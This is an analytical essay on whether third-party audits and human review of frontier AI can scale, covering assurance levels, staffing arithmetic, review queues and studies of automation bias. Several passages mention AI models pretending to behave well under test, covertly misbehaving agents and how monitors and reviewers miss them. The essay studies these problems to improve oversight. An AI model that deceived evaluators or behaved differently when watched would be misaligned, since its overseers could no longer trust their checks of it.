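# Can AI safety measures that rely on outside human review and audit scale?

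## What outside review and audit of AI consists of

In outside review of AI, an AI system, its outputs or its developer is checked by people who did not build the system and do not answer to those who did. Most of this review concerns a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities and publish results in documents called system cards. They also let some outsiders test the models, and a few outsiders have recently begun to examine how the companies handle risk.

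Some of those outsiders work for the non-profits METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by models, and SecureBio, which focuses on biological risks. Others work for commercial firms such as Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity tests, and Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. The British and American governments run their own testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the dedicated organisations together probably employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI.

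### Checking a case, a model or a company

In case review, people judge single outputs, actions or users. For example, a chatbot's filter might flag a conversation in which a user seems to be planning suicide, and a reviewer would read it and decide whether to bring in a crisis service. Companies often hire contractors for this work. The contractors are outside the development team, but they follow the company's rules, so they aren't independent in any strong sense. The work grows with use, so if twice as many people talk to the chatbot and nothing else changes, reviewers have twice as many flagged conversations to read.

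Evaluation is testing or analysis of a model or a practice, and it need not include a judgement against a standard. For instance, the British and American institutes have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. The work of evaluation grows with the number of models and versions rather than the number of users, because one good test of a version serves everyone who uses it.

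In an audit, an independent party uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. The standard may be a law, industry practice or the company's own published safety policy. An early and modest example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined the company's methods and evidence. It had also read an unredacted safety document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. The number of audits grows with the number of companies, but each audit takes more work as the company adds models, data centres and staff.

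Brundage and colleagues think that evaluating only a company's models, and not the company itself, invites what they call abstraction errors, where a correct finding about one part is mistaken for a finding about the whole. An evaluator may establish that the flagship product is well controlled while a riskier model runs inside the company. After the test, the company may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool without changing the model itself. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still help when the user splits the task into innocent-looking pieces. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it without the company's safeguards. At least two frontier companies have already lost research secrets to theft.

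An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. Embedded evaluators may carry out evaluations or contribute to an audit. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of position, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

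Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how far a sceptical reader may rely on an auditor's conclusion. An auditor who spent a year reading a company's internal records may deserve much more trust than one who spent three weeks typing questions into its model. A high level does not mean that the company is safe, since an auditor could in principle be very sure that its safeguards are bad.

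| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, queried from outside with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company; a few key staff | $300,000–600,000 | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; internal safety documents, decision records and past incidents; staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
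| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models including their weights; training data; internal messages about safety; any area of concern | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely trusts what the company says. Standard tests will reveal some dangerous abilities, and reading the company's documents will reveal obvious discrepancies between them and its stated policy. The auditor will miss abilities that only skilled prompting reveals, systems the company has not mentioned, and any difference between what the documents describe and what staff do. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably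 help with novel cyberattacks. That is useful to know, but it quickly becomes outdated and provides little information about the rest of the company.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests to see whether the results match, compares release decisions with the written rules, and confirms that the model examined is the one customers are using. This should catch sloppiness and selective reporting of flattering results, but it will not catch a company determined to lie, because the auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

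The upper two levels differ from the lower two in that they address deception. At AAL-3, auditors watch training and deployment as they happen and account for the company's computing power, so that a large secret training run would leave some of it unaccounted for. Someone other than the company has to pay the auditors. Even then, someone could have corrupted the monitoring equipment, or several parties could be colluding. AAL-4 is meant to address most of that remaining risk with multiple independent teams, physical tests of chips and rewards for whistleblowers. It is modeled on arms control, and its intended uses include verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

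Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields, and they describe the cost figures as having "very high uncertainty".

The scheme's proposers want audits to happen, which doesn't make it wrong but is relevant to judging it. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded a non-profit called AVERI to promote outside audits. He explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that the group does not aim to become a large auditor, though it plans pilot audits. Several of his co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would get the work. Nobody has yet tested whether two teams working at the same level would reach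 the same conclusion.

### How far practice fell short in January 2026

Brundage and colleagues found most existing work limited even by the standard of the lower levels. Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer. Testing rarely lasted more than a few weeks and sometimes lasted only days. Each engagement ran under its own confidential contract and assessed the system at one point in time, with no arrangement for noticing when a later change made the result outdated. Evaluators looked mainly at models. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture and no outside testing of Chinese models before release. Companies took part voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with evaluators, Google DeepMind disclosed less about its own, and Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent.

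Common rules for evaluators have only begun to appear. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has issued a first standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the evaluation's result. Brundage, whose colleagues helped write it, calls it an early "bronze standard".

Brundage and colleagues think outside organisations could not meet the demand if every frontier developer asked for the highest levels at once. They think broad coverage at the lower levels is probably achievable, by drawing on academics and on firms that already do audits or security testing. This informed guess is their most direct answer to whether outside review can scale.

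### Why outsiders at all

A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result. A firm racing to release a more capable model also decides whether that model is too dangerous to release, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, quotes Brundage on what he saw at OpenAI: "They kind of write their own rules." Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations, and founded the organisation that became METR, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. As a warning from another industry, Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators deferred too much to the manufacturer's own certification and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

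Publishing more about a company's safeguards would help, but outside review would still be needed. Some details are useful to attackers, others are trade secrets, and much of the rest means little to a reader without training. An outside expert is meant to read the secret material and tell everyone else what conclusions it supports.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading developers, describes a less adversarial purpose. It lists three functions: confirming that the company's own tests were sound, studying the same question with different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the company lacks. Only the first two test the company's claims. An outsider performing the third is closer to a consultant, so a count of "outside assessments" that includes all three will overstate how much independent checking happens.

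The Forum also insists that outsiders can only complement internal teams, who know the systems far better. Internal teams surely do know more, but that doesn't remove their conflict of interest. Brundage and his co-authors also see audits as a complement, and they ask for much deeper access so that outsiders' lack of knowledge matters less. There is still little direct evidence that any of this makes AI safer. The faults found by the British and American institutes show that outsiders can catch things developers missed or had not fixed, but not how much the outsiders themselves missed.

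### Why outsiders are hard to supply

Anthropic says an evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Each is scarce, and increasing one can reduce another.

Evaluators' access depends on the developer's goodwill. Even those who have access describe practical obstacles, such as tight limits on how many questions they may send, or an update halfway through that invalidates earlier results. A more serious problem is that the information a company guards as intellectual property may be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. Reuters reports that this overlap has led to disputes and redactions.

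Qualified auditors are scarce because the job takes both technical skill and knowledge of governance, and, as Kahn notes, the companies they would audit often hire away the few people who have both. Brundage proposes mixed teams, with some members from an accounting firm, some from a company that tests computer security by trying to break in, and others from a safety non-profit or a university. An evaluator must also be able to tell when a test has failed, for example because the model was only pretending to behave well, and an experienced accountant won't learn to do that in a short course.

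Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no stake in the company and does not depend on it for money or operations, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and an evaluator who hopes to see the next model has a reason to soften a report on the current one. Financial auditing rules treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies more than about 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. A specialist AI auditor would struggle to stay below that threshold because there are so few frontier developers to serve.

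Many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them or worked there recently. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding all of them may leave too few auditors, while admitting them without conditions brings back the conflict of interest. They suggest a reasonable compromise in which lead auditors hold no shares directly in the company under audit, everyone else discloses their holdings, and recent employees take only narrow technical roles.

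### What it would mean to scale

Wide use of these safeguards depends partly on uptake, the share of those who could or should adopt a safeguard that actually do. Apart from a few laws that call for outside audits, uptake depends on developers volunteering. Protection can be poor even when uptake is high, because a developer may set up case review and leave most flagged conversations unread. A more informative measure is effective coverage, the share of all cases needing protection in which the safeguard operates and works. As an invented example, suppose developers responsible for 80 per cent of such cases adopt review, reviewers get to half of those cases, and they act correctly in nine out of ten of the cases they review. Effective coverage is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36 per cent.

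Reviewers in that example reach only half the cases because their capacity is limited. Capacity is how much checking of a given quality the available people, tools and facilities can do in a given time. Adding resources helps only if they ease the binding constraint, the shortage that currently sets the limit. When a biosecurity evaluation is waiting for one of the few biologists qualified to judge it, more computing power will not speed it up.

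A safeguard may still not work when someone needs it. A company may change its filters months after an audit, so the audit's findings may no longer apply. A chatbot that refers a suicidal user to a crisis line relies on an organisation that the developer does not run or staff, and that may already have more callers than it can answer.

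## How staff numbers limit what can be checked

Case review needs more staff as use grows, while the work of auditing depends on the number of developers and major models. Use can multiply within a year or two, but a team of auditors could stay fairly small during that time.

### How many reviewers case review needs

The number of reviewers follows from four quantities:

reviewers needed = cases × share flagged × time per case ÷ productive hours per reviewer

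A hypothetical company's AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails or changing files, perform 1,000,000 actions a day. An automatic filter flags 0.5 per cent of them, or 5,000, for human review. If each review takes 6 minutes, the reviews take 500 hours a day. At 6 productive hours per person, the company needs about 83 reviewers on duty every day, or about 117 on the payroll if each works five days a week.

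If use grows eightfold and nothing else changes, the filter flags 40,000 actions a day and the company needs about 667 reviewers on duty. If the company has enlarged its pool by half, to 125, each reviewer gets 320 flagged actions a day instead of 60, which leaves a little over a minute for each action.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors are costly, gives the review load as W = V × L, where V is the number of outputs that need review and L is the reviewer time each one takes. If volume rises by 60 per cent a year, and time per item rises by 25 per cent because agents do longer and more complicated jobs, the load doubles every year (1.6 × 1.25 = 2). A company that forecasts only its output volume would hire too few reviewers.

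Spare capacity at the start delays a shortage of reviewers by less than one might expect. If load and capacity both grow at steady compound rates, load overtakes capacity after ln(s) ÷ ln(G ÷ H) years, where ln is the natural logarithm, s is initial capacity divided by initial load, and G and H are the yearly growth factors of load and capacity. If a company starts with 1.5 times the capacity it needs, its load doubles each year, and its capacity grows by 20 per cent a year, it runs out in under ten months. If it starts with twice as many reviewers, giving it 3 times the capacity it needs, it runs out after about two years and two months, or sixteen months later.

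Improving the filter can help more than hiring reviewers, because most flags are false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers when nearly all actions are harmless. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 at the invented company is harmful, which makes 100 a day. The filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless actions, about 5,000. Reviewers then read roughly 56 harmless actions for every harmful one. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.05 per cent and the filter still caught 90 of the 100, about 10 reviewers could handle the original traffic. About 79 could handle eight times as much, which is fewer than the 83 the company started with. Whether a filter can improve that much without missing more harmful actions would have to be tested, and the answer probably varies a lot between kinds of harm.

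### What happens when reviewers are too busy

A company with exactly 83 reviewers for 500 hours of daily work would fall behind, because flags don't arrive evenly. Reviewers can't save unused time from a quiet hour for a busy one, and the backlog from a busy hour stays until someone clears it.

The simplest mathematical model of a queue has one reviewer and cases that arrive at random and take varying times to handle. The average wait before review starts is ρ/(1−ρ) times the average handling time, where ρ is the load, the share of the reviewer's time that incoming work fills. If cases take 6 minutes on average, the wait is 24 minutes at 80 per cent load, nearly two hours at 95 per cent and almost ten hours at 99 per cent. At 100 per cent or above, the queue keeps growing and the wait has no stable average.

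This overstates the delays for a big team. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building governance rules into AI agents, uses a version of the model in which several reviewers share one queue. With 100 interchangeable reviewers at 95 per cent load, the average wait for 6-minute cases is less than 75 seconds, because somebody is nearly always about to finish. A large pool of generalists can therefore safely run close to full capacity, but a lone specialist can't. Long waits are likely for cases that only a few people are qualified to judge, such as biology questions.

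Both versions assume that cases arrive independently, but they often don't. If a trick for getting round an AI model's safeguards spreads online, thousands of related flags may arrive in an afternoon. Under a standard approximation for the single reviewer, the wait is 2.5 times as long when the gaps between arrivals vary twice as much as the simple model assumes.

Sharing doesn't help once the load exceeds 100 per cent. The invented company's 125 reviewers can clear 7,500 flags a day at 6 minutes each, which leaves 32,500 of the day's 40,000 unreviewed. After a week the backlog is 227,500, which would take a month to clear even if no new flags arrived. If the company can't hire fast enough, it can let cases wait, shorten the checks or raise the threshold for flagging.

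Delay is acceptable if the action can still be undone when a reviewer reaches it. *SARC* compares the expected wait with the action's "reversibility window", the time during which it can be undone. If a payment becomes final after an hour, a review that starts after a two-hour wait is too late, even if the queue is stable. If no reviewer can respond in time, *SARC* requires the system to treat the action as denied. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across several organisations, sets a maximum load per reviewer. Above that limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

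Denying actions by default until a reviewer is free trades a safety problem for inconvenience to users, since most of the blocked actions would have been harmless. The company will then be tempted to loosen the rule. Delay can also be dangerous in some cases. An agent's request to delete a database can wait until morning, but cutting off a suicidal person until a reviewer is free could itself do harm.

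Shorter checks prevent a backlog, and every case still gets a decision, so the company's records may show no problem. But reviewers become less accurate, and experiments are needed to measure how quickly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests a sensible way for a company to test its own reviewers, which is to mix known bad outputs into their work and count how many they catch. It also suggests tracking approvals per hour and the time spent on each case.

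The company could instead raise the threshold so that the filter flags about 0.09 per cent of the 8 million actions rather than 0.5 per cent, which would produce 7,500 flags. This might miss little if the filter ranks the most dangerous actions near the top, but the company wouldn't know whether it does, because nobody reviews the actions below the threshold. *SARC* argues that engineers should choose the flagging rule and the number of staff together, because the rule determines how much work arrives.

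There is a little evidence that selective review helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 2025 experiment in which sending selected cases to people raised the share of misbehaviour caught by about 15 per cent over blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The experiment used covertly misbehaving agents in an artificial setting, so the gain could be quite different in ordinary software work or at another false-alarm rate.

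### Checking a sample

A company that mainly wants to know how often its system goes wrong can have people read a random sample of cases. If a fault occurs in a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in n cases is 1−(1−p)^n. For a rare fault, a 95 per cent chance of seeing it requires about 3/p cases. That is about 30,000 cases for a fault that occurs once in 10,000, and about 3 million for one that occurs once in a million.

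The required sample hardly depends on how many people use the system. Reading 30,000 cases at 6 minutes each takes 3,000 hours, whether the system performs 1 million actions a day or 8 million. If the company did this for a new version every month, it would need about 27 full-time reviewers, assuming 220 working days a year. With sampling, the workload therefore grows with the number of versions rather than with use. This is the best reason I can see in the arithmetic to think that human checking of outputs could scale.

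The company gives up the protection of individual users. A one-in-10,000 fault happens 100 times a day at the original volume and 800 times a day after eightfold growth, and a sample catches almost none of those instances. Even if reviewers found no faults in 30,000 cases, there could still be nearly 800 a day at the higher volume. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only half, the required sample doubles to 60,000.

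The sample must also resemble the cases that matter. A fault may appear only in one language or only when an attacker is looking for it, and a random sample of ordinary traffic would contain few such cases. The problem is worse if the system behaves differently when tested. The p in the formula is then the frequency of the fault during the test, which may be zero even if the fault is common in use. If it is zero, no sample of test cases, however large, will reveal the fault. Drawing the sample from real use helps, provided the system cannot tell which cases reviewers will read.

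### How losses add up

Even a well-staffed review queue does not protect people whose cases never enter it. Public health researchers have long tracked such losses. Tanahashi (1978), in *Health service coverage and its evaluation*, divided health service provision into stages, from the allocation of resources to the desired result, and defined a measure of coverage for each. *Unmet needs for hypertension diagnosis among older adults in Myanmar* lists the five stages as availability (the service exists for these people), accessibility (they can use it), acceptability (they are willing to), contact (they do) and effectiveness (they receive effective care). A health ministry that counts only its clinics is measuring availability, and will overestimate how many people receive effective care.

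The losses can be large before treatment begins. *Barriers to Accessing Eye Health Services in Suburban Communities in Nampula, Mozambique* applied Tanahashi's model to eye care. Problems of availability and accessibility reduced potential coverage by 57 per cent, and problems of acceptability and contact brought the total reduction to 66 per cent. That left about a third of people covered, before accounting for whether the treatment worked. The people surveyed lived on the edge of a city and were better off than most people in the province, so rural coverage is probably lower.

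A group of experts convened by the World Health Organization and UNICEF later standardised the idea. In *Effective coverage measurement in maternal, newborn, child, and adolescent health and nutrition*, Marsh, Muzigaba and colleagues (2020) report that the group defined effective coverage as the share of people in need of a service who had a good health outcome from it. One of the seven steps in the group's version is whether the facility had its staff and equipment ready when the patient arrived. Where an outcome is hard to attribute to a particular service, Marsh and colleagues accept the share of people in need who received care that met quality standards as a substitute. People reviewing AI systems would often need that substitute too, because they would find it hard to prove that a harm would have happened without their review.

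In case review of AI, too, each stage's share applies only to the cases that got through the stage before. Suppose 80 per cent of harmful actions occur in systems with case review, filters flag 90 per cent of those, reviewers read every flag and judge 85 per cent of the harmful ones correctly, and the company acts in time on 95 per cent of those judgements. Effective coverage is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 58 per cent, even though no single share is below 80 per cent.

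If the eightfold growth happens, reviewers can read only 7,500 of 40,000 flags, or 19 per cent. If they choose flags at random, effective coverage drops to about 11 per cent. It would rise only to about 14 per cent if every remaining developer adopted review and their reviewers were equally overloaded. Providing enough reviewers for the existing systems would bring it back to 58 per cent.

The shares also affect one another. If the 125 reviewers rushed through all 40,000 flags and their accuracy on harmful actions fell from 85 to 40 per cent, effective coverage would be about 27 per cent, which is still higher than if they read a fifth of the flags carefully. On these numbers, rushing gives higher coverage as long as accuracy stays above 16 per cent, although rushed reviewers would probably block more harmless actions as well. Multiplying figures from separate studies is also risky, because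 the harmful actions that reach reviewers may be unusually easy or hard to judge.

### How many auditors a government needs

The yearly workload for audits is the number of developers multiplied by the number of major models each releases in a year and by the work per model. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, made the most explicit attempt to estimate the staff required. They studied nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, in fields such as aviation, medical devices and accounting. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where risks were severe and uncertain, information was sensitive, checking was expensive and a few firms dominated the market.

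One paper concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in the most critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could check company governance, most security arrangements and ordinary test scores under public supervision. With the work divided this way, a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of auditing staff.

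Stein and colleagues reached that figure by estimating how many people at each American regulator do audit work, dividing by the annual revenue of the industry it regulates, and scaling the result to $25 billion, the US generative AI industry's 2024 revenue. The last column here multiplies their published ratios by 25.

| Regime | Audit staff | Revenue used, $ billion | Published staff per $ billion | Staff for a $25 billion industry |
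|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 0.36 | 66.67 | 1,667 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 63 | 28.92 | 723 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 11 | 0.81 | 13.58 | 340 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 185 | 6.54 | 164 |
| Telecoms devices | 8 | 9.7 | 0.24 | 6 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | 161 | 0.19 | 5 |
| Accounting | 2 | 145 | About 0 | Under 1 |

The nuclear row contains an error. Dividing 36 staff by $0.36 billion gives 100 staff per billion dollars, not 66.67, so the scaled figure should be 2,500, which is above the range of 1,250 to 2,000 that Stein and colleagues give. The telecoms ratio seems to use worldwide revenue instead of American revenue, but the corrected figure is still only about 21 staff.

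A bigger problem is that the revenues measure different things. For nuclear plants and the power grid, the revenue is what the sector spends on cybersecurity, a small fraction of what it earns from electricity. For aviation it is sales of commercial aircraft, and for AI it is the income of the whole generative AI industry. Dividing the 36 nuclear staff by the income of the nuclear power industry would give a far lower ratio, so I would set the two cybersecurity rows aside. The conclusion that AI needs hundreds of auditors then depends on AI being more like aircraft or medical devices than like radio equipment or company accounts. That may well be right, but we can't tell from the staffing figures, and Stein and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how critical advanced AI is.

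We also can't infer how many people a regulator needs from how many it employs. The aviation ratio comes from the Federal Aviation Administration, which relied too heavily on Boeing's own certification of the 737 MAX. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the regimes worked, and they describe their staffing figures as "only a first, simplistic estimate".

They also concede that the demand for audits does not necessarily grow with the size of the AI industry. I think this is the most serious weakness. If revenue grew tenfold while the same companies released the same number of models, the aviation ratio would give 7,230 auditors instead of 723.

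Their other estimate avoids this problem because it starts from the work needed for a single model. They asked 11 people from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how much staff time each part of an audit would take. For a demanding regime one to three years ahead, respondents estimated that four kinds of test would each occupy 10 to 100 people for a month: attempts by experts to draw out dangerous knowledge, tests for behaviour such as deception or self-copying, studies of how people interact with the model, and assessments of its effects on society. Together these tests would take 40 to 400 person-months per model, and the rest of the audit would take little time by comparison.

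If six developers, the number that Stein and colleagues assume when they estimate market concentration, each released two major models a year, the twelve models would occupy 40 to 400 full-time staff at 40 to 400 person-months each. This range is wider than it should be because it adds up the low and high ends separately. But it overlaps with the aircraft and medical device figures and doesn't depend on anybody's revenue, so I find "hundreds" believable as an order of magnitude. That would be a large demand on a field whose dedicated organisations probably employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI in total.

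This estimate depends heavily on how often developers release models, and very little on how many people use them. Stein and colleagues' respondents were estimating the work for one new model or one significant update. If the six developers each released a significant update every month, the same calculation would give 240 to 2,400 auditors. In the simple queue, a single specialist team that takes a month per model and is busy 80 per cent of the time would keep each model waiting four months on average, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. Scheduling releases in advance would shorten the wait, but several companies releasing at once would lengthen it. For such surges, Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms. Auditors could also treat most updates as minor and skip the full set of tests, but someone with access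 to the model would have to check that the updates were minor.

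## How well people review machine output as volume grows

The worked example of effective coverage assumed that unhurried reviewers judge 85 per cent of harmful actions correctly. People in recent experiments have often done much worse, even with only a few cases to check.

One cause is automation bias, the habit of adopting a machine's advice without checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, which attributed the habit to a shortage of attention. People were especially likely to skip checks when they had a lot else to think about. So a growing queue cuts the time for each case and probably also makes reviewers more likely to accept the machine's advice unchecked.

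### Whether adding a person helps

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them helped in some kinds of work, including creating content and tasks at which people beat the AI, according to MIT Sloan, Malone's business school. Reviewers are therefore most useful when they can do the job better than the machine, which becomes rarer as models improve.

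Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published up to June 2023, so the systems in their sample are all older than the ones people check now. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three newer randomised trials with doctors, and their results look similar. In the first, from 2024, access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and they didn't reliably beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI again had no clear advantage over the AI alone.

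A safeguard depends on what people do when the machine is wrong, which average scores don't show. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this from summer 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others, and the gap was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment.

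Only three of the six suggestions were wrong, so the loss on those three would be about 28 points if the doctors did equally well on the rest. Training didn't fully protect the doctors from wrong suggestions. It may still have helped, but every doctor in the trial had received it, so there is no untrained group to compare them with.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether citations help doctors tell good advice from bad. They built an assistant called CORA that searches medical literature and cites its sources. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions and could change each answer after seeing CORA's answer and citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

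In 48 decisions, the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. The citations may not explain the whole difference, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the supportive ones at random, and a doctor who was already half persuaded may have been readier to see support. Still, most people would call glancing at an answer's sources careful review, and here it often led doctors to abandon a correct answer.

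The published figures also imply that CORA alone correctly answered about seven in eight of the 192 questions whose citations three doctors rated. That's slightly better than the doctors did with its help, though on a different selection of questions.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of how often medical AI gives harmful advice, warns that a more accurate model can make people more likely to accept its remaining errors. The overall result can still improve. Suppose a system is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and reviewers catch half of the errors, so 10 get through. If a better system is wrong in only 4 cases, at most 4 errors get through, even if reviewers trust it so much that they catch almost none. Patients are better off, but the reviewers contribute very little, and a company that still counts them as a safeguard is counting the model's accuracy twice.

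### Checking the work of AI agents

An agent's work is harder to check than a single answer because the reviewer has to judge a long piece of work they didn't do themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six small tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and had a silent fault in the remaining two, where the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks didn't prove the code was right.

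Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a usable result, or 39 per cent. The rate varied from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so a different choice of tasks could have produced a very different average. In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have found few of these mistakes.

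Programmers who rated themselves as more skilled fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent longer on the tasks where they caught the fault (10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8), but some of that time presumably went on repairing it, so the gap exaggerates the value of reading slowly.

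Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at how often participants caught silent faults after the agent had visibly failed. Participants caught 12 of 24 on the next task, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, which is too few to conclude that a visible failure keeps people alert for just one task. The published counts also add up to 13 catches after a visible failure, while the overall rate of 40 per cent implies 14. If the missing catch belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18 per cent.

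Better displays are an obvious remedy, and Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested several in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). They ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows a log of its steps. In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once with the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts at it ended with a wrong answer.

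For the last study, the researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). All three figures are rough because the study had 12 participants. Still, a company that adopted such a display might see its reviewers clear more cases per hour and conclude that its review capacity had grown, even though the reviewers were missing about as many errors as before.

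Reviewers repeatedly accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. Summaries of the process made this worse, and full logs were too long to read.

### When the dangerous case is rare

Faults were common in the experiments on doctors and programmers, but in a working service perhaps one action in several thousand is harmful. A reviewer who approves everything is therefore right nearly every time and gets almost no practice at recognising harmful actions.

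Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user's permission before it runs commands. Through a research vendor, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

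The fall within a session looks like fatigue, but it could also reflect differences between testers. People who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth sooner, so the testers who met the dangerous command late may have been careless from the start. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and they didn't know that the study was about permission requests. Anthropic published the result as part of its case for letting an automatic classifier approve most actions instead, and it reports that the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. These concerns don't show that the 13.6 per cent figure is wrong, but an independent repeat with working developers would be valuable.

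If the accuracy in the worked example fell from 85 to 13.6 per cent, effective coverage would fall from 58 to about 9 per cent, even with enough reviewers to read every flag. A dedicated reviewer who knows that a filter has flagged each case should do better than a tester trying to finish a coding task. But the invented company's reviewers read 56 harmless actions for every harmful one, which is much like the late part of those sessions.

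### A company that doubled its output

Experiments last an hour or two, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 months at one software company, from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers there submit each code change as a pull request, which a colleague would normally read before anyone merges it into the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

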